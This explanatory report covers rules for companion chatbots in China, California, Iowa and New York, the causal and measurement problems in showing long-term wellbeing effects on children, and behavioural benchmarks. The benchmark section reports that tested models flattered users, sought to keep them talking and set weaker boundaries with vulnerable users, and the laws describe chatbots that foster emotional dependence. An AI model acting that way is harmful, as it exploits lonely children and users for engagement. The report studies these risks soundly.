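# Demonstrating that an AI system can protect long-term wellbeing

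## What do the laws require developers to show?

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses like a person and can sustain a social relationship with a user over many conversations. Some companies sell these systems as friends or romantic partners, and general-purpose assistants can take on the same role when a user keeps coming back for company. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers in China and several American states wrote rules for these products, mostly with children in mind. Some of the rules make a product's release depend on the provider being able to protect mental health, or on the product not being capable of psychological harm. Such rules presuppose a protective capability, which is the ability of a system, with its safeguards, to keep users' wellbeing or development from harm over time.

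Nobody can observe on launch day whether an AI system protects long-term wellbeing. A regulator has to decide whether to allow a chatbot on the market before its long-term effects are known. Loneliness, depression, or a habit of confiding in software instead of classmates develops over months and years, differs from child to child, and has many other causes. A user who is 13 at launch will be 18 before anyone knows how their adolescence turned out, and the company will have replaced the product several times by then. Postponing the decision also affects young people, because they already use these systems. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) cites a JAMA study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used AI chatbots for mental health advice.

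Lawmakers have tried five kinds of condition, and each would have a company put something different on the table.

### China: the provider must possess the capability

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. A public consultation had run from 27 December to 25 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026), and the Measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thought patterns and way of talking to sustain an emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants and educational services, as long as these do not involve ongoing emotional interaction, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' summary,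 *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

The key provision is Article 10, which requires providers to have "safety capabilities", according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's complete Japanese translation of the Measures. The article gives four examples: protecting privacy and personal information, warning of the risks of excessive dependence, guiding users on emotional boundaries, and protecting mental health. It also forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or lead them into addiction. Article 8 also bans pandering to users so heavily that the service induces emotional dependence (reliance on a chatbot for emotional regulation or company, to the point of distress without it or neglect of other relationships).

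One can possess a capability in the way a building possesses a fire extinguisher, or in the way a surgeon possesses skill. An inspector can check the extinguisher by looking at the wall. For the surgeon, someone has to look at the patients. Article 23, which fixes the contents of the safety assessment that a provider must file with the provincial authorities, leans heavily towards the wall. The assessment must concentrate on:

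- the state of the provider's safety measures
- the handling of training data
- how the provider identifies users in extreme situations, responds and intervenes
- the number of users, how long they use the service and their ages
- protective measures for minors, elderly people and similar groups
- the handling of complaints and reports
- the correction of major safety risks that the provider found or the authorities pointed out
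- other matters that merit close assessment

A provider must carry out this assessment when it launches a service or adds related functions, when new technology substantially changes the service, when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, when there is a risk to national security or the public interest, or when the authorities order an assessment. Provincial offices review the reports in writing every year.

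Time spent is the item most closely related to users' wellbeing, but it is a poor measure of it, because two hours of use a day may be a symptom of distress, a comfort or a cause. Just Security notes that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, the danger for which the rule is best known, and covers it only indirectly, through usage figures and general reviews of safeguards. The last item is open-ended and would let regulators ask for more, but the other seven don't require a provider to follow any user for even a week. Harm that has already occurred matters mainly for penalties. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (roughly $15,000 to $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences.

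Chinese officials seem aware that the rule leaves much unspecified. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, called for work on supporting standards. The largest companies shut down user-built AI personas on Doubao and Qwen around the day the rule took effect, without waiting for those standards. The two services had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, respectively, in March 2026.

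### California's vetoed bill: the product must not be capable of harm

AB 1064, a California bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have set a much stricter test. It would have let companies offer a companion chatbot to children only if the product was not foreseeably capable of any of the harms the bill listed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), describes AB 1064 as complementary to SB 243, a narrower 2025 law on disclosure and suicide protocols.

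Taken literally, the test lets a single conversation in which the chatbot coaches a child in self-harm show that the product is capable of it, but no number of harmless conversations can show that it is not. A system that produces open-ended text can always meet an input that nobody tried. The word "foreseeably" softens the test by excluding harms that no reasonable developer could have anticipated. But what a developer can anticipate depends on the state of research, which is thin for slow effects such as a gradual withdrawal from friends. "Foreseeably" therefore makes the condition workable for crude and immediate harms but leaves it vaguer for slow ones.

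### Iowa: clinical trial data must exist

The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 647* came closest to requiring medical evidence. It would have kept minors off publicly available chatbots, except those whose primary purpose is mental health support, counselling or therapy. A deployer could have offered one of those to a minor if a licensed professional had evaluated the minor and recommended it, the developer had significant documentation of its testing, and peer-reviewed clinical trial data demonstrated that it would be a "safe, effective tool" for the minor's condition. The bill also set conditions on disclosure and risk protocols.

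The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2715*, the successor to that bill, dropped the general ban but kept the trial condition for therapeutic chatbots. It also created a separate category, "AI companion", for chatbots designed to simulate a romantic or emotional bond. Deployers of AI companions had to take reasonable steps to find out who was a minor and to notify parents of suicidal prompts, but they didn't need a trial. The bill required proof of effectiveness only from those who promised treatment, much as the law does for medicines. The trial condition would therefore not have covered the product most likely to become a lonely teenager's confidant, because it promises no treatment.

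The law that Iowa enacted does not include even this narrower demand. The Iowa Legislature's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services*, the final text of SF 2417, contains no trial condition. The governor approved it on 2 May 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Operators must tell minors that they are talking to AI, must not give them rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, and must take reasonable measures against sexual content and against statements that simulate romance or emotional dependence on the child. They must also have a protocol for suicidal users. An operator may not knowingly program the service to present itself as professional psychological care, but a company can satisfy that provision by making no claims about treatment, however people use the product.

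### California's enacted law: the provider must assess the risk first

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires a procedure where AB 1064 contained a standard. According to the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the new duties begin on 1 July. They also note that the law defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do rather than how a company markets it, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

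Under the enacted text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), an operator that admits children must document a "comprehensive risk assessment" before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment concerns four "covered harms" caused by a child's use of the chatbot: foreseeable physical or financial harm, "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child", a highly offensive intrusion on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must then take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it identified. Independent auditors later check compliance.

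The statute is more specific about evidence than the Chinese rule. The risk assessment must contain "a summary of the results of any evaluation of each covered harm", a description of the method, citations to the public benchmarks and research that the operator consulted, and an account of any evaluations that do not rely on public benchmarks. A behavioural benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or simulated conversations used to score a system's replies. An operator that relied solely on public benchmarks must justify running no other evaluation. This is the closest the enacted Chinese, Californian and Iowan texts come to regulating the quality of evidence, but the requirement is mild because the operator chooses the evaluations and writes the justification.

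Earlier drafts were stricter. One included a duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor, and another required operators to assess the likelihood of such harm (CalMatters, 2026). The legislature removed both provisions before passage. The remaining requirements include one test with actual people. By 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their interface on representative samples of children and parents to learn whether families can find and use the safety features. The test isn't meant to measure how the children are doing.

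A child who suffers "actual harm" from a breach of the main design duties can sue for damages, as can a parent on the child's behalf. Emotional harm qualifies only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

### New York: the provider must leave features out

New York's S9051B defines which chatbot features are unsafe for minors instead of leaving companies to judge long-term harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. The law contains a dozen definitions of "unsafe AI companion features" that become illegal in conversations with anyone under 18, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. These features include suggestions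 that the chatbot is a real person with emotions or has an actual relationship with the child, flattery, sexually explicit material and encouragement of secrecy. The law firm Fox Rothschild also lists outputs framed as the AI's personal opinions or as emotional appeals. The attorney general can sue, and penalties can include shutting the chatbot down and destroying data.

Under a ban of this kind the legislature has already made the causal judgement, namely that flattery and pretended friendship are bad enough for children to forbid. A dispute is then about transcripts: did the chatbot flatter the child or not? That makes for easier evidence, though less easy than it sounds. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational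 responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." And if the legislature has guessed wrong about which features do the damage, perfect compliance will protect nobody. (California hedged here. SB 1119 also contains a list of this type, and operators must take reasonable measures against excessive praise, simulated romantic interest and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.)

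### No outcome study in the enacted texts

An outcome is a change in a person's life or health, such as loneliness, sleep or depression. The Chinese Measures, California's SB 1119 and Iowa's SF 2417 do not require companies to measure outcomes in users over time and compare them with anything. Of these three, only the Chinese rule was in force in early December 2026. Published accounts of New York's law describe prohibited outputs and penalties. According to Just Security, Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 focus on acute harms such as suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and for minors also on specific manipulative tactics. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of Iowa's bill contained the only explicit demand for trial data, but it covered only therapy products and was removed before enactment.

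A charitable reading is that legislators regulated what they could inspect. But Article 10 refers to protecting mental health, and SB 1119 refers to harm caused by a child's use, both of which concern outcomes. A company or regulator that takes this language seriously needs a basic understanding of causal evidence.

### What one child's year can reveal

In a hypothetical case, a 13-year-old named Nora has just changed schools and talks to a companion chatbot for an hour most evenings. After a year, she scores 46 on a loneliness questionnaire, where higher scores mean more loneliness and the average for her age is 40. Did the chatbot cause her above-average score?

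The chat logs are the easiest thing to check, and they show how the chatbot behaved. Suppose every reply to Nora was kind, none flattered her, and the chatbot gave her a helpline number on the one night she sounded desperate. That good behaviour would not guarantee a good outcome for her loneliness, because a year of kind replies may have filled the evenings in which she would otherwise have made a friend. Conversely, a clumsy, preachy chatbot might do her no harm because she gives up on it within days. Nora's own opinion of the conversations does not show whether they were good for her either. In the JAMA study, 91.7 percent of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot found it helpful, but that figure records their opinion of the advice and doesn't measure what happened to them afterwards.

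To call the chatbot a cause of her score is to compare it with a score that nobody will ever see. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the system, or with a different one. Write Y(1) for Nora's loneliness after a year with the chatbot and Y(0) for her loneliness after the same year without it. The effect on Nora is

Y(1) − Y(0).

Her loneliness score with the chatbot, Y(1), is 46. If she would have scored 48 alone in her room, the chatbot reduced her loneliness by two points, even though she is lonelier than most of her classmates. If she would have scored 41, it made her five points lonelier. We can't tell from her record which is true, because it is the same in both cases.

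The obvious remedy is to look at other children who do not use chatbots. Say that users of Nora's age average 46 and non-users 40. The gap of six points looks damning, but children do not take up chatbots at random. Those who have changed schools, fallen out with friends or live with quarrelling parents may be both lonelier and keener on a companion that is always available. This is confounding: something else influences both the use and the outcome. The gap between the groups splits into two parts,

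observed gap = effect on the users + gap that would have existed anyway.

If the users would have averaged 47 without their chatbots, the six-point difference breaks down as 46 − 40 = (46 − 47) + (47 − 40), or 6 = −1 + 7. In that case, the chatbots lowered loneliness by one point, but the raw comparison suggests they raised it by six. Confounding can just as easily make a product look better than it is, for instance if children with attentive parents are the ones who get the safeguarded version. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as a change of school.

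Randomisation prevents systematic differences between the groups being compared. Suppose a researcher recruits 200 children aged 13 and flips a coin for each to decide who gets the chatbot. The coin flips are unrelated to who changed schools or whose parents quarrel, so the two groups differ beforehand only by chance, and chance differences matter less as the groups grow. A later difference between the groups then estimates the average effect of being given the chatbot. This estimate applies only to the comparison the researcher set up. A trial of a chatbot against no chatbot cannot show whether a different chatbot would have been better, and a four-week trial cannot show the effect in the fifth month.

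Suppose the trial runs for a year and ends with an average of 42 in the chatbot group and 40 in the other. Whether two points is a lot depends on how widely children differ in the first place. The standardised effect size, d, expresses this as the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. With a standard deviation of 10,

d = (42 − 40) / 10 = 0.2.

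The chatbot group is a fifth of a standard deviation lonelier. Because d has no units, researchers can compare it with results from other questionnaires.

This estimate comes from 200 children, and another 200 would have given a somewhat different one. The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. With 100 children in each group, the usual 95 percent interval extends about 0.28 to either side of the estimate, here from −0.08 to 0.48. The chatbot could therefore be making children very slightly less lonely, or lonelier by almost half a standard deviation. A company might truthfully report that its trial "found no statistically significant harm", since the interval includes zero. But the trial would not have shown that the product is safe, because the interval also includes a harm that most parents would care about.

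Even a huge trial with a very narrow interval yields only an average effect, which can hide serious harm to some children. Suppose the chatbot makes 90 of 100 children one point less lonely and the other ten nine points lonelier. The changes sum to −90 + 90 = 0, so the average effect is zero even though one child in ten has become much lonelier. Randomisation cannot identify those ten, because nobody ever sees the same child's outcome both with the chatbot, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). A trial can compare averages within groups that the researchers have named in advance, such as children who were already depressed, if each group is large enough.

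The laws treat this gap between the average and the individual differently, though legislators probably gave it little thought. AB 1064's "not foreseeably capable" standard would have applied to any child, so an average effect of zero would have been no defence. SB 1119 refers to harm to "a reasonable child", which seems to mean the typical user and may leave out unusually fragile children. The Iowa bills demanded trial data showing that the chatbot would be safe and effective for "the minor's" condition. Because trials produce findings about groups, the licensed professional required to evaluate the child would have had to judge whether those findings applied to that particular minor.

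### Three meanings of "protects"

Suppose someone knew the true averages for children like Nora after a year: 40 with no chatbot, 46 with an ordinary companion chatbot, and 43 with a version with safeguards. Does the safeguarded version protect children?

If "protects" means *does no harm*, the chatbot fails, because children would have been three points better off without it. If it means *does less harm than the alternative*, and the alternative is the ordinary version, the chatbot succeeds by three points. If it means *improves wellbeing*, the chatbot fails, and would fail even with a score of exactly 40, which would satisfy the no-harm reading. These readings differ only in the comparison or the threshold, but they need different studies. A claim of improvement requires a demonstrated benefit. A claim of no harm requires someone to decide beforehand how small a worsening counts as none,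 because the interval around an estimate never narrows to exactly zero. A claim of less harm requires someone to specify the alternative.

That last choice is partly a matter of policy. When China's largest platforms closed their persona services, smaller apps kept running, and Just Security raises the possibility that users will move to them. For a child who would do so, the realistic alternative to the safeguarded chatbot is 46, not 40. Banning the safeguarded version makes that child worse off, though it helps a child who would have gone to football practice instead.

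SB 1119's duty to "reasonably mitigate" identified risks fits the relative reading best, because the operator has to make the product less dangerous than it would otherwise be. Iowa's phrase "safe, effective" required improvement, at least for a diagnosed condition. Article 10 of the Chinese Measures says only "protection of mental health", which is compatible with all three readings, so a provider that filed its assessment in July 2026 could not have told from the text whether 43 was a pass.

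## How is long-term wellbeing measured?

Nora's 46 was a score on a loneliness questionnaire, but "mental health" in China's Article 10 and "psychological or emotional harm" in California's SB 1119 both cover more than loneliness. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules*, a set of recommended questions for official surveys, has separate questions on how people judge their lives as a whole, which emotions they have, and whether life seems worthwhile to them. Mental health has its own module, which makes sense because a person can be discontented without having a disorder.

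Development is broader still. It covers what a child learns to do and the relationships she forms, including making friends, getting over a quarrel, sleeping properly and keeping up at school. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. A chatbot that is available all night might make a 13-year-old less lonely at midnight, but she might lose an hour of sleep and her marks might suffer by spring. Researchers would correctly report that the chatbot helped her if they used a loneliness scale, or that it harmed her if they used a sleep diary.

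A provider that claims its AI system protects long-term wellbeing has to name the outcome it will measure before seeing the data. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes and tests each at the usual 5 percent level, it has a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one effect by chance, even if the system affects none of them. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that studies of social media used such a mixture of wellbeing outcomes that nobody can tell how far the findings depend on the choice of outcome.

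### Five kinds of questionnaire

Many researchers measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its short form, the ULS-8, has eight statements, such as "I feel left out", which people rate from 1 (never) to 4 (often), so totals run from 8 to 32. *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*, which used the scale with Iranian students, reports that the short form correlates at 0.91 with the original 20 items. *Psychometric properties of the short-form UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) among Chinese adolescents* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 3,480 pupils aged 10 to 19. A three-item version covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated, and *Risk factors for loneliness* used it with children as young as 10.

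When people use companion chatbots, a better score on these scales is not evidence of more friendships. A girl who counts the chatbot as company can truthfully answer that she hardly ever lacks companionship. Her score improves, and her relief may be real, although she has made no friends. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial with adults, therefore used the ULS-8 to measure loneliness and the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale to measure contact with friends and family.

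The WHO-5 measures general wellbeing with five positive statements about the past two weeks: being cheerful, being calm, being active, waking up rested, and having a daily life full of interesting things. People rate how often each statement was true, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Multiplying the sum by four gives a score from 0 to 100. *Psychosocial well-being in middle schoolers*, a study of a school cycling programme, describes the WHO-5 as validated from age 11.

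The Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire (SDQ) comes closest to covering development. It has 25 items in five groups of five: emotional problems, conduct, hyperactivity and inattention, problems with peers, and kindness to others. The peer items include being picked on, having at least one good friend, and getting on better with adults than with other children. Parents and teachers can fill it in for younger children, and children can answer for themselves from age 11. Each item scores 0, 1 or 2, so the total for each group runs from 0 to 10. For emotional problems, a total of 0 to 3 from a parent's answers is close to average and 7 or more is very high, according to *Emotional problems across development* (Riglin, Dennison and colleagues, 2024).

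The PHQ-9 measures depression with nine questions that correspond to the symptoms doctors use to diagnose it. The PHQ-A is a lightly reworded version for adolescents aged 11 to 17. *The MindSKILLZ sport-based mental health promotion intervention for adolescents in Kenya*, a pilot study, used the original. PHQ-9 scores range from 0 to 27, with 10 to 14 indicating moderate symptoms and 20 or more indicating severe ones. Because the PHQ-9 is a screening tool, a high score means that a clinician should interview the child, but it isn't a diagnosis.

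Emotional dependence on AI, which the new laws repeatedly address, has the weakest instruments. Researchers have often adapted questionnaires about emotional dependence on another person by replacing the person with AI. Fang and colleagues did this for the adults in their study, and *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* (2026) did it for 1,622 adolescents, with five items and total scores from 5 to 25. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* uses four statements about relying on AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when it is unavailable, finding it hard to stop, and struggling to manage emotions without it. None of these statements covers neglect of other people, which is half of what makes dependence harmful. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) include negative impacts in the 20-item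 scale from *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, but they built it for Chinese college students.

Researchers also can't use a dependence scale to compare having a chatbot with having none, because a child who has never used one can't miss it. Fang and colleagues had to take their starting measurement after a week of use. The average was then 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little room for even an excellent safeguard to lower it.

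### What a score is worth

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to mood on the day, careless ticking or a misread question. Researchers estimate it by repeating the questionnaire after a short interval or by checking how well the items agree with one another. For the ULS-8, the agreement between items was 0.84 in the original validation, which is respectable. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.77 per item, or about 6.2 points on the total. Together, these figures give a typical error for one person of

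6.2 × √(1 − 0.84) ≈ 2.5 points.

The difference between two measurements includes the errors in both. One child's score therefore has to move by about seven points on a 24-point scale before anyone can be fairly confident that she has changed. Averages over hundreds of children are much steadier.

A measure is valid if its score reflects what it is supposed to measure. *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), a report by a scientific consortium for the British government, lists several checks of validity. A measure should agree with established measures of the same thing, not track unrelated things, and predict the behaviour or outcomes it ought to predict. A highly reliable measure can still fail these checks. The five dependence items for adolescents agree at 0.948, which is above the recommended ceiling of 0.90 cited in *Measurement Invariance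 of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (Cosma, Költő and colleagues, 2022). Items that agree more closely than that may be the same question in different words. A regulator would want to know whether children with high dependence scores go on to drop their friends, and answering that takes a follow-up study.

Measuring wellbeing also means deciding the smallest change that matters to the person concerned. In the Kenyan study, changes of 10 points on the WHO-5 and five on the PHQ-9 counted as clinically meaningful. Dependence scales don't even have an agreed score that signals danger. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that its eight-item scale has no clinical cut-off, and the study of older adults didn't use one either.

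These thresholds are meant for individuals and are easy to misapply to averages. If one child in five loses 10 points on the WHO-5 and the rest stay the same, the average falls by only two points. A company could correctly call that change in the average imperceptible, even though every child whose score changed got noticeably worse.

### The same score at 11 and at 15

Long-term claims involve children who are growing up, and the same question can mean different things at different ages. "Often complains of headaches" may be a sign of worry about school at seven and something else at 15. Measurement invariance means that a score stands for the same level of the underlying condition in different groups or at different ages. Researchers first check that the items belong together at each age, then that each item is equally closely tied to the condition, and finally that children with the same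 level of the condition give the same answers whatever their age. Averages can be compared only if this last property, called scalar invariance, holds.

The WHO-5 failed the first of these steps. Cosma and colleagues analysed answers from 74,071 pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 in 15 countries and regions, and found that the five items did not fit together acceptably as one measure across ages because the cheerfulness and calmness items overlapped. Without the cheerfulness item, the remaining four passed every step for age and gender, but only partly for country. A provider comparing 11-year-olds with 15-year-olds should therefore use these four items, and one comparing countries should be cautious even with these four.

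Two teams, using data partly from the same children, reached different conclusions about whether SDQ scores are comparable across ages. Speyer, Auyeung and Murray (2022), in *Longitudinal Invariance of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire*, analysed parents' answers to all 25 items in ALSPAC, a study that has followed some 14,000 British children since the early 1990s. They found that scores were comparable from age 7 to 16. Riglin and colleagues examined only the five emotional items, in ALSPAC and a younger cohort. In both, scores were not comparable between childhood and adolescence, although in the younger cohort they were comparable from 11 to 17. A shift in five items is probably harder to detect in a model of all 25. The narrower analysis is more relevant to claims about anxiety or low mood, and it suggests starting the comparison no earlier than age 11.

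A randomised trial largely avoids this problem. Both groups are the same age at follow-up, so a change in what the questions mean affects them equally. The problem is most serious when a provider with no comparison group reports that its users' scores "improved" between the ages of 10 and 14.

### How much did the child use it?

Outside a trial, researchers also have to measure chatbot use itself, most obviously by asking people how much they use it. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) gathered studies that compared people's estimates of their digital media use with device logs. Across 66 comparisons, estimates and logs correlated at only 0.38. Of 49 average estimates, three were within 5 percent of the logged average, 23 were too high and 23 were too low. Questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated even more weakly with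 logged use, at 0.25. Very few of the comparisons involved adolescents.

Error of this size hides real associations. If the errors are random,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Suppose that hours with a chatbot and loneliness truly correlate at 0.30, and that loneliness has the ULS-8's reliability of 0.84. If the logs are exactly right, the reliability of self-reported use is the square of its correlation with them, 0.38² ≈ 0.14. A survey would then find

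0.30 × √(0.14 × 0.84) ≈ 0.10,

whereas a study with perfect logs would find 0.30 × √0.84 ≈ 0.27. The survey would make a moderate association look negligible. (In a trial the researcher assigns the chatbot, so only the error in the outcome remains, and a true d of 0.20 shrinks merely to 0.18.)

Researchers who switched from self-reports to logs have mostly found weaker links between screen use and poor wellbeing, although this formula implies they should have found stronger ones. According to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, studies with logged screen time typically find little or no correlation with wellbeing. The errors in self-reports are therefore probably not random. Unhappy people may misjudge their use differently from contented people, in which case part of the association in earlier studies came from relying on self-reports.

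*Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (2025) compared app logs with self-reports from 495 adolescents in ABCD, a large American cohort study. The app recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents' estimates averaged 1.44 hours for the past year and 1.63 hours when given just after the tracking. Logs and self-reports both correlated weakly with behaviour problems, but only the past-year estimates correlated with internalising symptoms, meaning anxiety and low mood. This is weak evidence of a difference between the measures, because the correlation was just 0.05 and the past-year question covered a longer period than the app did. Average estimates don't always match logs this closely. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students estimated an average of 146 minutes a day, while the logs showed 102.

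Chatbot companies already hold the logs, including transcripts, but outsiders rarely see them. Researchers can get access through data donation, in which users request a copy of their own data, as British, European and Californian law entitles them to, and pass it on. The copy can cover the account's whole history. But the *Feasibility Study* warns that little is known about which users choose to donate, and the need for parental consent is another obstacle. Phone tracking apps cover several services at once, but they mostly record time and can count an app left open as use.

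The time a person spends with a chatbot is, on its own, a poor measure of its effect on wellbeing. Mansfield and colleagues consider self-reported hours of AI use an even more worrying measure than self-reported screen time, because AI will be part of so many different activities. An hour of algebra and an hour of confiding in a chatbot look identical in a usage log, and a person or program would have to read what a child wrote in confidence to tell them apart.

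Surveys of a few questions, repeated on the child's phone over a week or two, rely less on memory. They also show within-person change, which is how far a person moves from their own usual level, such as whether Nora's mood is lower than usual on the days after a long session. Fang and colleagues collected ratings of this kind before and after each daily conversation. Mood after a conversation doesn't measure wellbeing a year later, so these surveys are most useful when repeated periodically, say for one week every six months, alongside the longer questionnaires.

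### Late outcomes, sensitive ages and parents who disagree

Some of the most important outcomes appear only after a study has ended. Riglin and colleagues note that depression typically begins in adolescence or early adulthood, and panic disorder and generalised anxiety mostly in late adolescence or later. A trial that follows children from age 12 to 13 will therefore record few cases, whether or not the children use a chatbot. Early scores also only partly predict later ones. In ALSPAC, parents' ratings of their children's emotional problems at 13 correlated at 0.60 with their ratings at 25, which leaves almost two thirds of the variation at 25 unexplained.

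The effect of the same exposure may also depend on age. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben and colleagues, 2022) followed 17,409 young people in Britain between the ages of 10 and 21. Higher estimated social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 to 15, and both at around 19. The study relied on self-reported use and concerned social media, so we can't assume the same ages apply to chatbots. The findings are still a good reason not to average results across everyone aged 10 to 17.

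Finally, the results depend on who fills in the questionnaire. In the younger British cohort, parents' and 17-year-olds' reports of emotional problems correlated at only 0.58, and parents reported problems only at more severe levels than the young people did. Researchers can't simply trust one over the other. Parents see tantrums and tiredness but may not know what a child tells a chatbot at night. *Parental Mental Health, Gender, and Lifestyle Effects*, an Italian survey, suggests that parents with mental health problems may over-report their children's, while adolescents may under-report. The young people who left their own questionnaire blank were also doing worse, according to their parents, than those who completed it. A study that relies only on children's answers can therefore miss children who are doing badly.

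Children are best placed to report their own loneliness, and parents to report their children's conduct at home. A study must not compare parents' ratings at age 11 with the children's own ratings at 17 and report the difference as development.

### A claim that someone could test

"Our chatbot protects young people's mental health" gives a researcher nothing to work with. Here is a claim about children like Nora that could turn out to be false:

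- Population: 12- and 13-year-olds in California who already talk to a companion chatbot at least three evenings a week.
- Outcome: loneliness, as the children themselves report it.
- Instrument: the total score on the ULS-8, from 8 to 32.
- Time span: 12 months after the start, with further measurements at three and six months.
- Comparison: the new version with added safeguards against the version now on sale, with chance deciding who gets which.

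The claim is that the average score at 12 months will be lower with the new version. It uses the relative sense of "protects", so success would not show that these children are better off than they would be without any chatbot.

Naming the instrument matters because two measures of loneliness gave different results in one study of chatbot users. The size of the difference should also be expressed in points on the scale. If scores vary as much as Fang and colleagues found in adults, a d of 0.2 is about 1.2 points on the ULS-8 total, roughly the change in a child's score when one answer moves from "often" to "sometimes". The provider should also record contact with friends, in case the scores fall only because the children have come to count the chatbot as company. To make the same claim about depression, the provider would need a second specification that uses the PHQ-A instead of the ULS-8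 and extends well past the age of 14.

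## What do behavioural benchmarks show, and where do they fall short?

Testing the claim about Nora's loneliness would take a year and a large group of children, while a behavioural benchmark takes far less time and needs no children. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of evaluating one company's model at around $220. Developers can afford to run such tests before every release, and California's SB 1119 expects operators to cite the ones they consulted. But a benchmark scores the model's replies, so it doesn't directly test a claim about a child's loneliness.

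### How a benchmark is built

A benchmark needs situations to test, a way of getting replies, a rubric (written rules for what counts as a good or bad reply), a judge who applies the rubric, and a formula that turns the verdicts into a score. INTIMA, a benchmark for companionship, has a simple version of each. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) picked 53 detailed personal accounts from 698 posts in Reddit's ChatGPT forum that contained the word "companion". From these they listed what people do when they treat a chatbot as company, such as giving it a name, preferring it to people or telling it about a death. Three language models then wrote four messages for each behaviour, and the final set has 368 messages covering 31 behaviours.

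The model under test receives each message with no conversation before it and replies once. Another AI model, Qwen-3, then rates the reply as low, medium or high on several traits. Some traits reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, human-like expressions of feeling, attempts to keep the user talking, and suggestions that AI is better company than people. Others maintain boundaries, such as pointing the user to other people or refusing a human role.

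Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. All four reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Gemma-3 did so most and Phi-4 least. The researchers were most concerned that boundaries weakened as users sounded more vulnerable, though this varied between models. Claude was the most likely to resist taking on a human role when the user talked about love or friendship. When the user described loneliness or a mental health problem, Claude and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, and o3-mini set more.

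INTIMA's rubric builds in the judgement that setting few boundaries is bad for a lonely user. In reply to a message about anxiety and depression, Phi-4 recommended a mental health professional, while Claude wrote, "It's completely okay to not be okay right now." INTIMA counts Phi-4's reply as setting a boundary, but a user who already has a therapist might have needed Claude's. Nobody tracked how either reply affected a real person, so the judgement rests on psychological theories of attachment and of one-sided bonds with media figures.

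The original test also relied on one judge and one reply per message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the rubric with three AI judges, which gave three different ratings in only about 1.6 percent of cases. That figure doesn't show how often two judges outvoted the third.

### Conversations with a simulated user

People seldom reveal suicidal thoughts in their first message, so a test of single messages misses much of what matters. The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, which instead tests conversations with a simulated user, an AI model instructed to play a person. It covers only suicide risk. Its 100 personas differ in age, isolation, history and willingness to talk about suicide. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium risk and 30 at low risk, and the other ten are controls at no risk. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, or 200 in total, each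 of up to 30 turns.

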